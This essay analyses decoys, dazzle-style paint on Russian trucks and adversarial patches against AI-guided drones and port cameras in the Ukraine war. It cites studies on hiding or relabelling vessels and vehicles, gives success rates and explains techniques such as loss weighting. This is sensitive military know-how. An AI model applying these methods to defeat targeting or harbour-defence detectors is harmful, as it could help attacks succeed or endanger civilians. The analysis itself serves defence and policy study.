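Suppose an army places d decoys for each real target, and the enemy cannot tell them apart. The chance that an object picked at random is real is 1 / (1 + d). If the enemy uses one munition on each object, it spends on average

N = 1 + d

munitions for each real target it fires on. With three decoys for each real launcher, the enemy needs four munitions, and the one aimed at the real launcher may still miss.

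Few decoys are perfect. If the enemy fires on a fraction f of the decoys and a fraction r of the real targets, the average becomes

N = 1 + d × f / r.

A detector that accepts 20 percent of the dummies and 90 percent of the real launchers reduces the average from 4 munitions to about 1.7. But it misses a tenth of the real launchers, so the decoys still protect some of them.

El Español reports that some Chinese inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* gives a price of up to $100,000 for an Inflatech decoy, which four soldiers can set up in ten minutes. A Hornet drone reportedly costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. The table's assumptions are three perfect decoys per real target, one Hornet per object and $500 for a cheap inflatable.

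| Decoys | Cost of three decoys | Cost of Hornets per real target fired on |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000 |
| Cheap inflatables, $500 each | $1,500 | $24,000 |
| Inflatech's most expensive, $100,000 each | $300,000 | $24,000 |

The cheap inflatables cost their owner $1,500 and make the attacker waste three drones worth $18,000. The expensive ones cost their owner $300,000 and waste the same three drones. On purchase price alone, a decoy that a single munition destroys is worthwhile only if it costs less than the munition. Cheap attack drones therefore weaken the usual economic case for decoys, which assumes that the enemy will use an expensive missile.

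An expensive dummy may still be worth its price if it saves an F-16. Decoys can also use up the attacker's munitions, which may be in shorter supply than its money. Rob Lee, a military analyst, told the Washington Post that a Kalibr missile fired at a fake launcher in a field cannot be used against a Ukrainian city.

Decoys can also support attacks. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025), two unnamed Ukrainian military sources say that Ukraine sends decoy drones to make Russian air defences fire, so that armed drones can pass while the defenders reload. Other decoys make Russia waste interceptor drones. Russia uses its Gerbera, a plywood and styrofoam relative of the Shahed attack drone, in a similar way.

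It is unclear how many inflatables Russia has bought. *Rusia trimite tancuri gonflabile pe front*, a Romanian account of the Telegraph's investigation, reports imports worth at least 10 billion roubles (about €111 million), enough to buy more than 200,000 decoys at €500 each. But the import figure comes from a customs code that makers of inflatables use, which may also cover other goods, and many of the decoys may cost far more than €500. TechRadar's *De faux avions militaires à quelques centaines de dollars* says the total value is hard to establish and cites Russian media reports that purchases of dummy equipment totalled almost $600,000 in 2021.

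### False reports that cost only time

A decoy can be useful even if nobody fires at it. El Español points out that Russia's dummies are also meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to check each target. Checking takes longer when the decoy is more convincing.

Suppose an analyst needs 30 seconds to reject a cloud or boulder that the software has marked as a vehicle, but five minutes to reject a good dummy, because that requires a second image from another angle or sensor. At these invented rates, a hundred good dummies would take as long to reject as a thousand obvious false alarms, about 8.3 hours. One analyst could check 12 dummies an hour, so if the software reported 20 an hour, the backlog would grow by eight every hour. Real launchers in that backlog could drive away before anyone looked at them.

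Analysts could raise the confidence threshold, but a good dummy may score as high as a real vehicle, so a higher threshold would remove faint real targets and leave the dummies. Zhang and colleagues expect that false alarms might eventually force users to ignore the software. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, argues that commanders who fall for decoys also start to doubt their own intelligence reports.

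Commanders who do not notice the deception can instead underestimate how many weapons the enemy has left. Russia would have made this mistake about Ukraine's launchers if it really believed it had destroyed as many as it claimed.

### When a decoy endangers someone else

Dummy military equipment is generally lawful, but its position determines who is exposed to an attack on it. A wooden launcher in an empty field mainly endangers the soldiers who put it there, but placing it beside a block of flats could draw a cruise missile onto the flats, even if the missile hit exactly where its operators intended.

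RFE/RL reports that the aircraft painted on military airbases were meant to draw missiles onto empty concrete. When a helicopter was parked on one of the outlines, a missile that mistook the outline for a fighter would have destroyed a real aircraft. The mannequins are a greater concern because they stand beside roads, and RFE/RL reports that civilian and military vehicles share some of the roads where Ukraine's drones attack trucks. A drone that dived at a dummy machine gun could kill people in a passing car.

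The other methods can put the danger in places that are harder to predict. A computed pattern creates a false target wherever someone leaves it, and a bystander would see only a coloured mat. A jammer does not have to be near its false target. Delaying the echo by ten millionths of a second makes the target appear 1.5 kilometres further from the radar, possibly in a village with no military equipment and no decoy to absorb a missile sent to those coordinates.

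The danger also depends on what the weapon does if it recognises the decoy at the last moment. A drone that stays on course hits the decoy, while one that breaks off and crashes may hit whatever is below. If the drone resumes its search, it may select another object nearby. Better recognition of decoys could therefore lead it to attack a misidentified truck instead of harmlessly hitting a plywood decoy.

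## What is known about camouflage against AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine?

In late May 2026, photographs appeared that showed Russian army trucks covered in black and white stripes, including the wheels and tyres. Most commentators concluded that the paint was meant to confuse the recognition software of Ukrainian drones, which had begun to attack trucks far behind the front.

### The attack on the supply roads

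Russia supplies its forces in the south along the R-280 highway, which runs through the occupied cities of Mariupol, Berdiansk, Melitopol and Henichesk to Crimea. UNN reports that Ukraine stepped up its strikes on trucks and fuel tankers on the road in May. The strikes are part of a wider programme of medium-range drone attacks on depots, command centres and transport routes, which Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* calls "Logistic Lockdown". According to УНІАН's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*, the drones could strike regularly because Russian air defences had weakened.

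Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, retelling a Telegraph article, reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, about four a day. Medium-range strikes had quadrupled since February. Origo's *Ilyet még biztosan nem látott* (2026) describes dozens of burnt-out vehicles beside the road and drivers who refused to use it. Some filling stations in Crimea sold no more than 20 litres of petrol at a time. Russia sent mobile gun teams to guard the roads and escort convoys, but UNN says they were not effective enough. Paint is cheaper than such patrols, so Russian units had reason to try it even without proof that it worked.

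### The Hornet and its operator

Most accounts connect the paint with the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026. RFE/RL gives its price as $6,000 and Vesti.bg as about $4,600. It has a range of up to 200 kilometres, according to Origo, and a Starlink satellite link that resists jamming. Its recognition software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment.

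The operator can confirm or adjust the targets the software suggests, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Since nobody has to steer the final dive, one operator can supervise several drones.

Accounts differ on whether the Hornet can also choose a target without an operator. Some experts suggested to RFE/RL that it can, and UNN cites Russian bloggers who say the same of a newer "Hornet-2". Brave1 maintains that a human authorises every strike. Both sides have an interest in their version, and none of these accounts documents a Hornet strike made without an operator's approval.

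### Stripes and swirls

The earliest dated mention of the paint is a 29 May post on X, reproduced in Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026). It says that Ukrainian channels had published images of a striped KamAZ truck and that the pattern was reportedly meant to complicate targeting by Hornets. Two days later, a Russian military blogger shared a photograph of a striped KamAZ and described the paint as an attempt to confuse drone guidance, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report.

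On 4 June, RFE/RL described a truck with a swirling black-and-white design and suggested that the patterns might already be evolving. The dates make this doubtful. TWZ had published pictures of both this design and a striped one on 1 June, three days after the first known post. For the patterns to have evolved in those three days, Ukraine would have had to retrain its software and load it onto drones, and Russia would have had to notice and repaint. The stripes were also on a KamAZ-5350 and the swirls on a Ural-4320, as Авто24's *Для чого росіяни фарбують військові вантажівки в камуфляж "зебра"* points out. The pictures could equally well show two workshops trying out their own ideas.

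By July, some Russian drones also carried dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in The Economist. The roadside mannequins followed in November. Berliner Zeitung linked them to the striped trucks, but relied on RFE/RL's June reporting for its information about the trucks.

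### How the paint might work

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, textures and gradients with labels. If its training pictures show forest-green trucks marked with the letter Z, it may depend on those features. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint puts the truck "out of distribution", meaning it differs from the examples used to train the detector. The detector's confidence may then fall below its threshold.

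De Cubber adds that developers keep military detectors narrow so that a model trained on military buses, for example, does not label school buses as military. This narrowness could also make a detector easier to defeat with paint, because it accepts less variation in how the objects it has learned look.

Unlike an adversarial patch, this mechanism requires no computation or knowledge of the detector, since a soldier with a brush can make a truck look unusual. Nobody has shown that Russia optimised the stripes or the swirls against any model. It might have had access to one, since Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026) mentions a photograph from May of a Hornet stuck on the roof of a Russian van. Russia could in principle copy the software from an intact Hornet, but the accounts of the paint do not mention it doing so.

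A strange-looking vehicle can still be easy to detect. In digital tests by Woo and Lee and by the RAND team, random patterns cut AP sharply for one detector and not at all for another. None of these tests used broad stripes over a whole truck, so they do not show how the Russian paint affects detection.

Broad stripes have an advantage over a finely detailed patch because a camera can record them from farther away. If each stripe is 30 centimetres wide, the pattern repeats every 60 centimetres. A camera needs at least two pixels per repeat to record the pattern, so its ground sample distance must be 30 centimetres or less. From farther away, the black and white merge and the truck looks plain grey. The paint is therefore most likely to matter at middle distances, after the stripes become visible and before the operator has chosen a target.

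### The tyres on Russian bombers

From about August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres laid across them. One image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS at the Engels-2 base with tyres on its wings and on top of the fuselage. TWZ suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera image with a stored picture. In the same period, Russia gave its warships in Crimea shading that broke up their outlines, and some airbases used painted outlines of aircraft as decoys.

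In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and data. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Because of her position, this is the most authoritative public statement that such a simple change can affect recognition software.

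Later accounts claimed more than Moore did. Libertad Digital writes that Central Command officials confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. In her quoted remarks, Moore mentions neither Ukraine nor any missile, and she gives no error rate. Her remarks support the view that tyres can interfere with a model's recognition of aircraft from above, but they are not evidence that tyres ever protected an aircraft from a strike.

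Tyres on aircraft are also only loosely comparable to paint on trucks. Tyres cover the edges of a wing and change its outline, while paint doesn't change a truck's outline or height. Because the aircraft were parked, an attacker whose missile matches targets against stored images could photograph them again with the tyres on and update those images. That would take much less work than retraining a detector to recognise painted trucks on the move.

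### People, heat and the last seconds of an attack

People can see a striped truck more easily than a green one. ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd drone regiment, as saying his drones would hit "zebras, ostriches or rhinos", but he gave no figures. Some Russian bloggers also doubted that the stripes would help. Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti pārkrāso tehniku, cenšoties apmānīt Ukrainas dronus un izglābt savu loģistiku* (2026) reports Kirill Fyodorov's point that the paint is no help against a manually flown drone, whether or not it is a Hornet. The channel "Two Majors" mocked the stripes as well.

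These objections are strongest once an operator has seen the truck. But an operator who supervises several drones may depend on the software to know where to look, and could miss a truck that the software fails to mark. In TWZ's view, the paint is meant to work while the drone searches, not during the final attack. By then the drone only has to follow an object that somebody has already selected, and high contrast may make that easier. The paint could therefore be of some use against a group of drones with one busy supervisor, even if it is useless against a drone with its own attentive pilot.

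Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet, objects that the painters misunderstood the dazzle paint they were copying. It says the British navy's 1917 paint was coloured as well as black and white, and hindered crews estimating a ship's range, speed and course through optical instruments, which is not how recognition software works. The outlet is right about the history, but its objection does not address De Cubber and Humphreys's argument, which depends on the paint being unlike the training data and would apply to any unexpected paint.

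Defense Express makes a more serious point about heat: a thermal camera records warm engines whatever the colour of the bodywork, and an operator using one might not even notice the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras. She said the paint offers very little protection if heat is the main means of detection. Neither Defense Express nor Marijan says which camera feeds the Hornet's recognition software, and that could determine whether the paint works against it.

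Paint can still affect a thermal image, and on a sunny day the stripes may show up as warm and cool bands. The bands would not hide the heat of an engine, but they might make the vehicle look unfamiliar there too. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, leaves open whether the paint reduces a truck's heat signature or whether Russia combines it with thermal camouflage.

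The paint could also make vehicles easier to identify. TWZ suggests that Ukraine could train drones to search for the pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Marijan warns that a detector trained too heavily on stripes might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle, which is a danger on roads that soldiers and civilians share.

### The cycle of repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the detector on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and start the cycle again. He does not say how long each cycle would take, and Brave1 declined to discuss specifics with RFE/RL.

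Computing is probably the shortest step in retraining a detector, since the RAND team trained its detectors in hours. Collecting and labelling pictures takes longer, as does checking that the new version still recognises ordinary trucks and loading it onto drones. A minute of video at 30 frames a second provides 1,800 images, but they show the same truck from similar angles. According to TWZ, developers can also train algorithms in a digital environment. They could, for example, paint stripes on a 3D model of a KamAZ and produce views from every side without waiting for more trucks to appear. With such methods, a round of retraining could plausibly take days or weeks rather than months, though no published account gives a measured time.

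The value of the paint depends on both sides' speed. If Ukraine needs r days to adapt to a pattern and Russia introduces a new one every p days, the paint can work for at most a share

r / p

of the time, as long as r is smaller than p. With 14 days to retrain and a new pattern every 56 days, that share is a quarter. If Russia changed the pattern every 14 days, the detector would never catch up.

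Russia would find that pace hard to keep because it has to repaint trucks one at a time, while Ukraine can copy a retrained model to every compatible drone. Ukraine can also collect training images of the first trucks painted in a new pattern before Russia finishes the last ones. A pattern used on only a few trucks may stay unfamiliar to the model for longer, but it protects only those trucks. Infobae similarly says that striped trucks will start to appear in the training data once there are enough of them.

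Russia would do better to vary the paint from truck to truck than to give the whole fleet a new design. TWZ says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and cites Moore's point that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain little once the next arrived. Ukraine's best response would be to train its detector on many random paint schemes at once, so that it learns to rely on a truck's shape. If that worked, further repainting would achieve little against daylight cameras.

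Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology programme, acknowledged to The Economist that the Russians were adapting but said that Ukraine was adapting faster. It has an interest in saying so and published nothing to support the claim. Even if Ukraine is adapting faster, the paint could still be worthwhile for Russia, because a few tins cost less than a week of a software team's work. Marijan sees the paint as part of a war of attrition, in which each side tries to make the other spend resources on adapting.

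### Photographs but no hit rates

The photographs are good evidence that somebody painted at least two trucks in two designs, but they are little help in judging how many others were painted. Lenta.ru wrote that soldiers had begun to experiment, while Jauns.lv reported painting on a massive scale, and neither gave a number. The pictures come from social media, and TWZ and France 24 do not say where the trucks were.

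The paint is probably meant to counter AI-guided drones, but this is an inference. Lenta.ru took its explanation from a Telegram channel and quoted no official statement. The timing fits the drone campaign, and there is no other obvious reason to make a supply truck so conspicuous during it. Humphreys and De Cubber offered informed reasoning on whether the paint reduces detections, but no test of a Ukrainian detector.

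Hit rates for trucks with and without the paint are missing. They can't be calculated from videos of destroyed striped trucks, because a truck that the software overlooked leaves no strike video. Tochnyi's count of 130 strikes has the same limitation because it excludes trucks that got through. A fair comparison would need the number of trips by striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. If drones hit plain trucks on a hypothetical 5 percent of trips, 60 striped trucks in a row would still get through unharmed about 5 percent of the time even if the paint had no effect. Russian crews could easily conclude from a few lucky convoys that the stripes work.

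Ukraine could get a clearer answer by painting a captured truck, flying a Hornet over it at several heights and comparing the software's scores with those for the same truck in green. Brave1 may have done this already, but it would have little reason to publish results that would show Russia which patterns work.

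## Does a fooled system miss its target or choose the wrong one?

A computed pattern usually makes a detector miss an object and seldom makes it assign a wrong label that the pattern's designer chose. In the most direct comparison, patches on attack boats hid some of them from a port's cameras, but the software never labeled one as a civilian craft. A disguise can produce that label without a computed pattern. The harm from either error depends on whether the software is used to select targets or detect attackers.

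### Patches on attack boats

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies shore cameras that watch for uncrewed boats carrying explosives. Ukraine has used such boats against warships and harbours in the Black Sea, and the Houthis in Yemen have used them against merchant ships. At 40 knots, a boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes, which leaves little time to identify it.

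He trained three detectors on about 25,000 pictures of vessels, with attack boats as one class among fishing boats, yachts, ferries and others. The detectors found 91 to 96 percent of the attack boats in unaltered pictures. He then digitally pasted a computed square onto the lower hull, about a third as wide as the shorter side of the box around the boat. He used the same optimiser for two goals. To hide the boat, it pushed every detection of it below the confidence threshold. To relabel the boat, it lowered the score for "attack boat" and raised the score for a fishing or pleasure boat, so that the camera would still report the boat, but as something harmless.

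| Model the attacker used to compute the patch | Boats hidden | Boats relabelled as civilian |
|---|---|---|
| The port's own detector | 18–23% | None |
| A larger or smaller detector of the same family | 18–29% | None |
| A detector of a different design | 5–8% | None |

Each percentage comes from only 33 to 37 pictures, so the difference between 23 and 29 percent is not meaningful. The zeros are more informative because they cover 420 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true rate of relabelling would very probably be below 0.7 percent. But they evidently reuse the same few dozen boats, and if only 35 of them count as separate trials, the limit rises to about 8 percent. The detectors had also learned to recognize attack boats from only 261 pictures. Reifschneider tested only one patch recipe and does not claim that relabelling a boat is impossible.

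The study's main strength is that one researcher tried to cause both errors with the same method. Many others try to cause only misses. *ARMOR*, for example, defines the attacker's goal as making a car evade detection. So the many misses in the literature partly reflect what researchers set out to achieve.

Even the hiding attack failed on most boats. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) also reports relatively low success against ship detectors and suggests this is because a patch is small compared with a ship and rarely covers its key features.

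A boat that the camera misses still shows up on radar, so a port can run a presence check that raises an alarm whenever the radar tracks something the camera has not detected. Reifschneider assumes such a check without testing it, but if it works, it catches the boats that the patches hid.

### A disguise and a check on movement

A boat that looks like a fishing boat passes the presence check, because the camera and the radar both register it and the camera labels it as harmless. The Houthis have used fishing boats in confirmed attacks, and some attack boats have carried dummies to look crewed. Such a disguise requires no knowledge of the detector, and it can deceive human lookouts too. Reifschneider assumed the disguise would succeed, without testing a disguised boat on his detectors, and looked for something else that would give the boat away.

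Reifschneider chose to check the boat's movement because an attacker can decide how a boat moves but cannot easily falsify what the radar measures. He used a week of position reports from vessels off the US coast to work out how fast each class of vessel normally travels and how fast it normally closes on a port. The software flags a supposed pleasure boat if it travels faster than 21.9 knots or closes on the port faster than 10.9 knots. The first limit is higher because pleasure boats often speed past a port without heading for it.

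He simulated each attack by replacing the last part of a real boat's recorded approach with a run at the port. When supposed pleasure boats turned straight for the port from within four nautical miles at 15 or 20 knots, the closing-speed limit flagged 94 to 95 percent of them, while the limit on speed alone flagged about 12 percent.

An attacker who knows the limits can approach at an angle. The closing speed is

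c = v cos θ,

where v is the boat's speed and θ is the angle between its course and the direction of the port. At 20 knots and 60 degrees, c is 10 knots, and the boat stays under both limits. But it then spirals in slowly. From six nautical miles, a boat that keeps its closing speed below 10.9 knots needs at least 31 minutes to arrive, compared with about 17 for a straight run at 20 knots. It can also spiral in and turn directly towards the port for the last mile. The software flagged 92 percent of the boats that did this within four nautical miles, but with a median warning of half a minute.

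These results depend more on the boat's movement than on the camera's label. When every class of vessel had the same closing-speed limit, the software still flagged 90 to 91 percent of the direct runs. A wrong label could weaken the check, because it allows passenger ferries to close at up to 28 knots. A small hull would be hard to disguise as a ferry, but a patch might in principle produce the ferry label. Reifschneider's relabelling attempts aimed only at fishing and pleasure boats.

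The check also flags innocent people. Its two limits together flagged 4.9 percent of ordinary approaches and 12.3 percent of those by pleasure boats. If 100 pleasure boats approached a port every day, the check would flag about 12 a day, or 4,500 a year, perhaps with no attack among them. A false alarm wastes some fuel if it sends a patrol boat to look, but it could kill a family on a day trip if it triggers a gun. Reifschneider recommends using the check to decide which alerts to look at first, not to stop boats automatically.

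These tests were all digital, with no patches on real hulls and with transponder reports in place of radar data. The reports omit small boats without transponders and the noise and false echoes of a real radar, so the flag rates are useful for comparing the two limits but not for predicting results at a real port.

### Patterns that did change the label

Other researchers have changed labels with patterns alone. Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, trained a neural network to classify pictures of ships as military or civilian. They then used its outputs as feedback to train a second network to generate patterns for parts of a warship. The patterns were very effective at making the first network label frigates as civilian.

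The group, most of it at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, then tested how far this result extends. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) used six pictures of frigates. When they pasted a checkerboard or parts of a cruise ship onto the hull, every network still labelled the frigates as military, so covering the hull was not enough. One computed pattern made the network it was designed against label five of the six frigates as civilian, but it had no effect on three networks trained on a broader collection of ships. A pattern computed against four networks at once made each of them label at least two of the six frigates as civilian.

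The patterns also need a clear view. In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues found that the more they degraded the patches, the harder the network was to fool. Reducing contrast and resolution weakened the patches more than adding noise did, and both are reduced when a ship is seen through haze from several miles away.

These networks could classify a ship only as military or civilian, with no option for "no ship", so every misclassified frigate was labelled civilian. The port's detectors could miss the boat entirely, and did so whenever a patch removed the correct label. The Norwegian results show that a pattern can make a warship pass as civilian to a classifier built to sort images of ships, but not that the same pattern would fool a detector that has to find the ship first.

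The 3D-printed turtle is better evidence that a pattern can force one particular label out of many. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues computed colours for the turtle's whole surface to make an image classifier label it a rifle, a class they had picked at random. In 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. They also designed a baseball to be labelled an espresso. The classifier gave it that label in 59 photographs and another wrong label in 31. About a third of the baseball's wrong labels were therefore not the one the team had chosen, even though the team had full access to the classifier.

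The closest counterexample to the boat study comes from traffic cameras. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch for a car's bonnet that makes a detector report the car as a bus. The patch worked on 88 to 95 percent of cars in digital tests. When the team printed it and drove remote-controlled toy cars towards a camera, it worked in 96 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for a printed patch of random colours. The success rate was 10 to 48 percent on detectors the team had not used to compute the patch. Computing one patch against three detectors at once raised the rate to 57 percent on a fourth.

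Reifschneider used the same loss function as Shapira and colleagues, but his attack did not make the detectors relabel any targets. He suggests that smaller targets, scarcer training data, different detectors or the viewing conditions may explain the difference, but he did not test these separately. Cars and buses may also have been easier for the detector to confuse. In one of the traffic videos, random colours alone led it to label 13 percent of the cars as buses.

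### Why a chosen label is harder to force

The YOLO detectors in the traffic study calculate the score of each box as

score = objectness × class score,

and the team set the confidence threshold at 0.25. Suppose a car has an objectness of 0.9 and a class score for "car" of 0.9, which gives 0.81. To hide the car, a pattern only has to bring that product below 0.25, for instance by lowering the objectness to 0.27. To turn the car into a bus, the pattern has to keep the objectness high, raise the class score for "bus" to about 0.28 or more, and push the score for "car" below the score for "bus". Many more combinations of scores make the car disappear than make it a bus.

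The steps also interfere with one another. If the "car" score falls before the "bus" score rises, either the detector stops reporting the box or a third class, such as "truck", scores highest. Shapira and colleagues therefore weighted raising the bus score four times as heavily as lowering the car score.

Non-maximum suppression, the filter for duplicate boxes, removes overlapping boxes only if they have the same label, so when a patch changes some of the boxes and not others, the detector reports a car and a bus in the same place. The team first had the software follow only the boxes that the detector still labeled "car". The resulting patch switched 55 percent of cars instead of 95 percent, and 43 percent of cars ended up with both labels. If a weapon's detector gave one vehicle both a military and a civilian label, the outcome would depend on whether its designers had written a rule for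 such conflicts, and on what that rule was.

Chosen labels carry over to other models even less reliably than misses do. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that images computed to get a chosen label from one model usually succeeded on that model but rarely on others, even when the researchers made the distortion stronger. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team reports that its attacks fooled many undefended networks about 90 percent of the time when they aimed for any error. When the team aimed for a chosen label and randomly varied the images during the computation, a step needed for printed patches to work outdoors, the networks typically gave some other wrong label.

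This difficulty can sometimes be overcome. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes attacks that forced a chosen label on models that shared no classes with the attacker's own model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks transfer better when researchers compute them on a robust model, one trained to resist small alterations, and proposes that such models rely on features that many networks share. For a fishing boat, those features might be the wheelhouse, the mast and the nets. A pattern that imitated them well enough to fool every detector would probably also fool a person, as an ordinary disguise does.

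The naval studies all tried to change the label from military to civilian. The reverse error is more dangerous to bystanders. The turtle is a small example, since the classifier took a harmless object for a weapon. Shapira and colleagues also had 89 percent of cars labelled as trucks, using a patch that works on any car, including one whose owner does not know what the sticker is for. The pattern does not have to be on the vehicle. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) shows a minivan that a classifier labelled as a traffic light because of posters with computed patterns on the wall behind it. None of these experiments used a detector of military vehicles, so it is unknown how easily a pattern could make one report a family car as a target.

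### How a miss can lead to an attack on civilians

A pattern that causes only missed detections can still endanger civilians, because the detector's users respond to the pattern. The numbers in this example are invented, but the mixed traffic resembles that on some of Russia's supply roads in occupied Ukraine.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 vehicles on a road are military. A detector with 90 percent recall reports 18 of them, along with about 10 of the 980 civilian vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The army that owns the military vehicles then paints them, perhaps with stripes like those on the Russian trucks, and recall drops to 40 percent. The other side lowers the detector's confidence threshold, which raises recall to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent.

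| Situation | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Share of reports that are right | Civilian vehicles hit by ten drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 18 | 10 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Paint, same threshold | 8 | 10 | 45% | 5.5 |
| Paint, lower threshold | 16 | 49 | 25% | 7.5 |

The last column assumes that ten drones each attack a different reported vehicle, picked at random, and that nobody checks the reports first.

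The paint alone removes trucks from the detector's list but adds no civilian vehicles. If the army attacks everything on the list, it hits fewer trucks and the same ten civilian vehicles as before. But if it has only ten drones to use that day, the expected number of civilian vehicles hit rises from 3.5 to 5.5, because they now make up a larger share of the list. Lowering the threshold brings back most of the trucks but also adds 39 civilian vehicles.

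The number of civilian vehicles reported for each military one is

w = f(N − m) / (r m),

where N is the number of vehicles, m the number of military ones, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. In the three situations, w is 0.5, 1.2 and 3.1. Halving the recall doubles w, and so does doubling the false-alarm rate. The mixture of traffic matters even more. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, as might happen close to the front, w would be only 0.06 with the paint and the lower threshold. The same paint and the same reaction to it are therefore far more dangerous on a civilian highway 150 kilometres behind the front than on a track used almost only by soldiers.

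Camouflage would more directly misdirect a weapon that attacks the best match in its search area. If paint lowers a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.3, a civilian bus with a score of 0.4 becomes the best match, and the weapon attacks the bus instead. A minimum score of 0.5 would prevent this particular error, but lowering the minimum to find more painted trucks could allow it again.

### Systems that attack and systems that defend

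If an attacking drone fails to detect a truck, the truck drives on and the people around it are unharmed. But if a port's defences fail to detect an attack boat, the people on the quay get no warning and may die as a result. The port's system has failed safe only in the narrow sense that it did not fire at the wrong target.

| Error | Software that selects targets to attack | Software that guards against attack |
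|---|---|---|
| It misses a military object | The target escapes | The attacker may get through, unless another sensor detects it |
| It labels a military object as civilian | The target escapes | The attacker may get through even though every sensor detects it |
| It labels a civilian object as military | Civilians may come under attack | Civilians may come under attack |

A disguised boat is therefore a bigger problem for a port than a patched one, although the same civilian label would protect the boat and everyone near it from an attack drone. The port also cannot solve the problem by lowering the speed limits in its software, because each reduction flags more pleasure boats.

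Software that steers a vessel, like software that guards a port, has to detect what is approaching. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a patch on a ship's wheelhouse that hid the ship from an uncrewed boat's detector. The researchers consider this one of the most likely attacks on such a boat. Rain, waves and poor light had already reduced the detector's score for the ship to 0.57, so the patch did not have to lower it far. If the boat relied on that camera alone, it might steer into the ship.

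Attack systems also perform a defensive task when they look for bystanders before a strike. If Maven had missed the shepherd in the drone video, the miss would have removed a reason to hold fire. Civilians can fall outside a detector's training distribution as easily as painted trucks can, for instance because of their clothing or what they are carrying, and a detector that misses them makes a strike look safer than it is.

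### Are misses the safe error?

The claim that misses are safe can apply only to software that attacks, and only when it misses its intended targets. Within those limits there is a good case for it. If a weapon finds no target and does nothing, bystanders are as safe as if nobody had launched it. Any later harm requires another decision by the army, such as lowering the threshold, sending more drones or searching a different road, and the army could decide otherwise. In the road example, an army that kept its threshold and reduced the number of drones in line with the number of reports would hit no more civilian vehicles after the paint was applied than before. The experiments also support the claim, because a pattern that fails to produce its chosen label often produces a miss instead.

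This defence works well for a single drone but less well over a campaign that lasts months. A commander whose drones used to find 18 trucks out of 20 and now find 8 is under pressure to respond, and lowering the threshold is the easiest response. Users' usual preference for high precision may weaken once supply trucks start getting through. There are no public figures on how armies adjust their thresholds when recall falls, though those adjustments matter more to the people on the road than the exact success rate of any patch.

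A commander can react to a drop in recall only if somebody notices it, and the operator never sees the missed trucks. The army would have to learn of them in some other way, for example from supplies that keep arriving at the front or from photographs of painted trucks on social media. If the paint works without attracting attention, the army has no reason to lower its detection threshold. Conspicuous stripes that soon appear in the news may prompt it to do so even if they barely affect the detector, which would then mistake more civilian vehicles with no such paint for targets.

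## Do abort rules and human operators stop a wrong engagement?

After a detector makes an error, an abort rule or a human operator can still prevent a wrong strike. An abort rule sets what the weapon does when the software finds no target or loses the one it had, so it does little against a decoy that the software accepts with high confidence. An operator can refuse to fire on the decoy, but may have less than a minute to do so and little information besides the software's label.

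### What a weapon does without a clear target

Suppose a weapon is hunting a truck and either never finds it or loses sight of it. Its designers can choose among five responses.

| Response | What happens to the truck | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | It escapes | Small, unless the weapon falls on someone |
| Ask an operator | The operator decides | Depends on the radio link and the operator's view |
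| Keep searching | It may escape | The weapon examines more objects and may accept a wrong one |
| Fly to the last known position | It may have driven on | The weapon hits whatever is there now |
| Attack the best remaining match | It escapes | The weapon hits something else |

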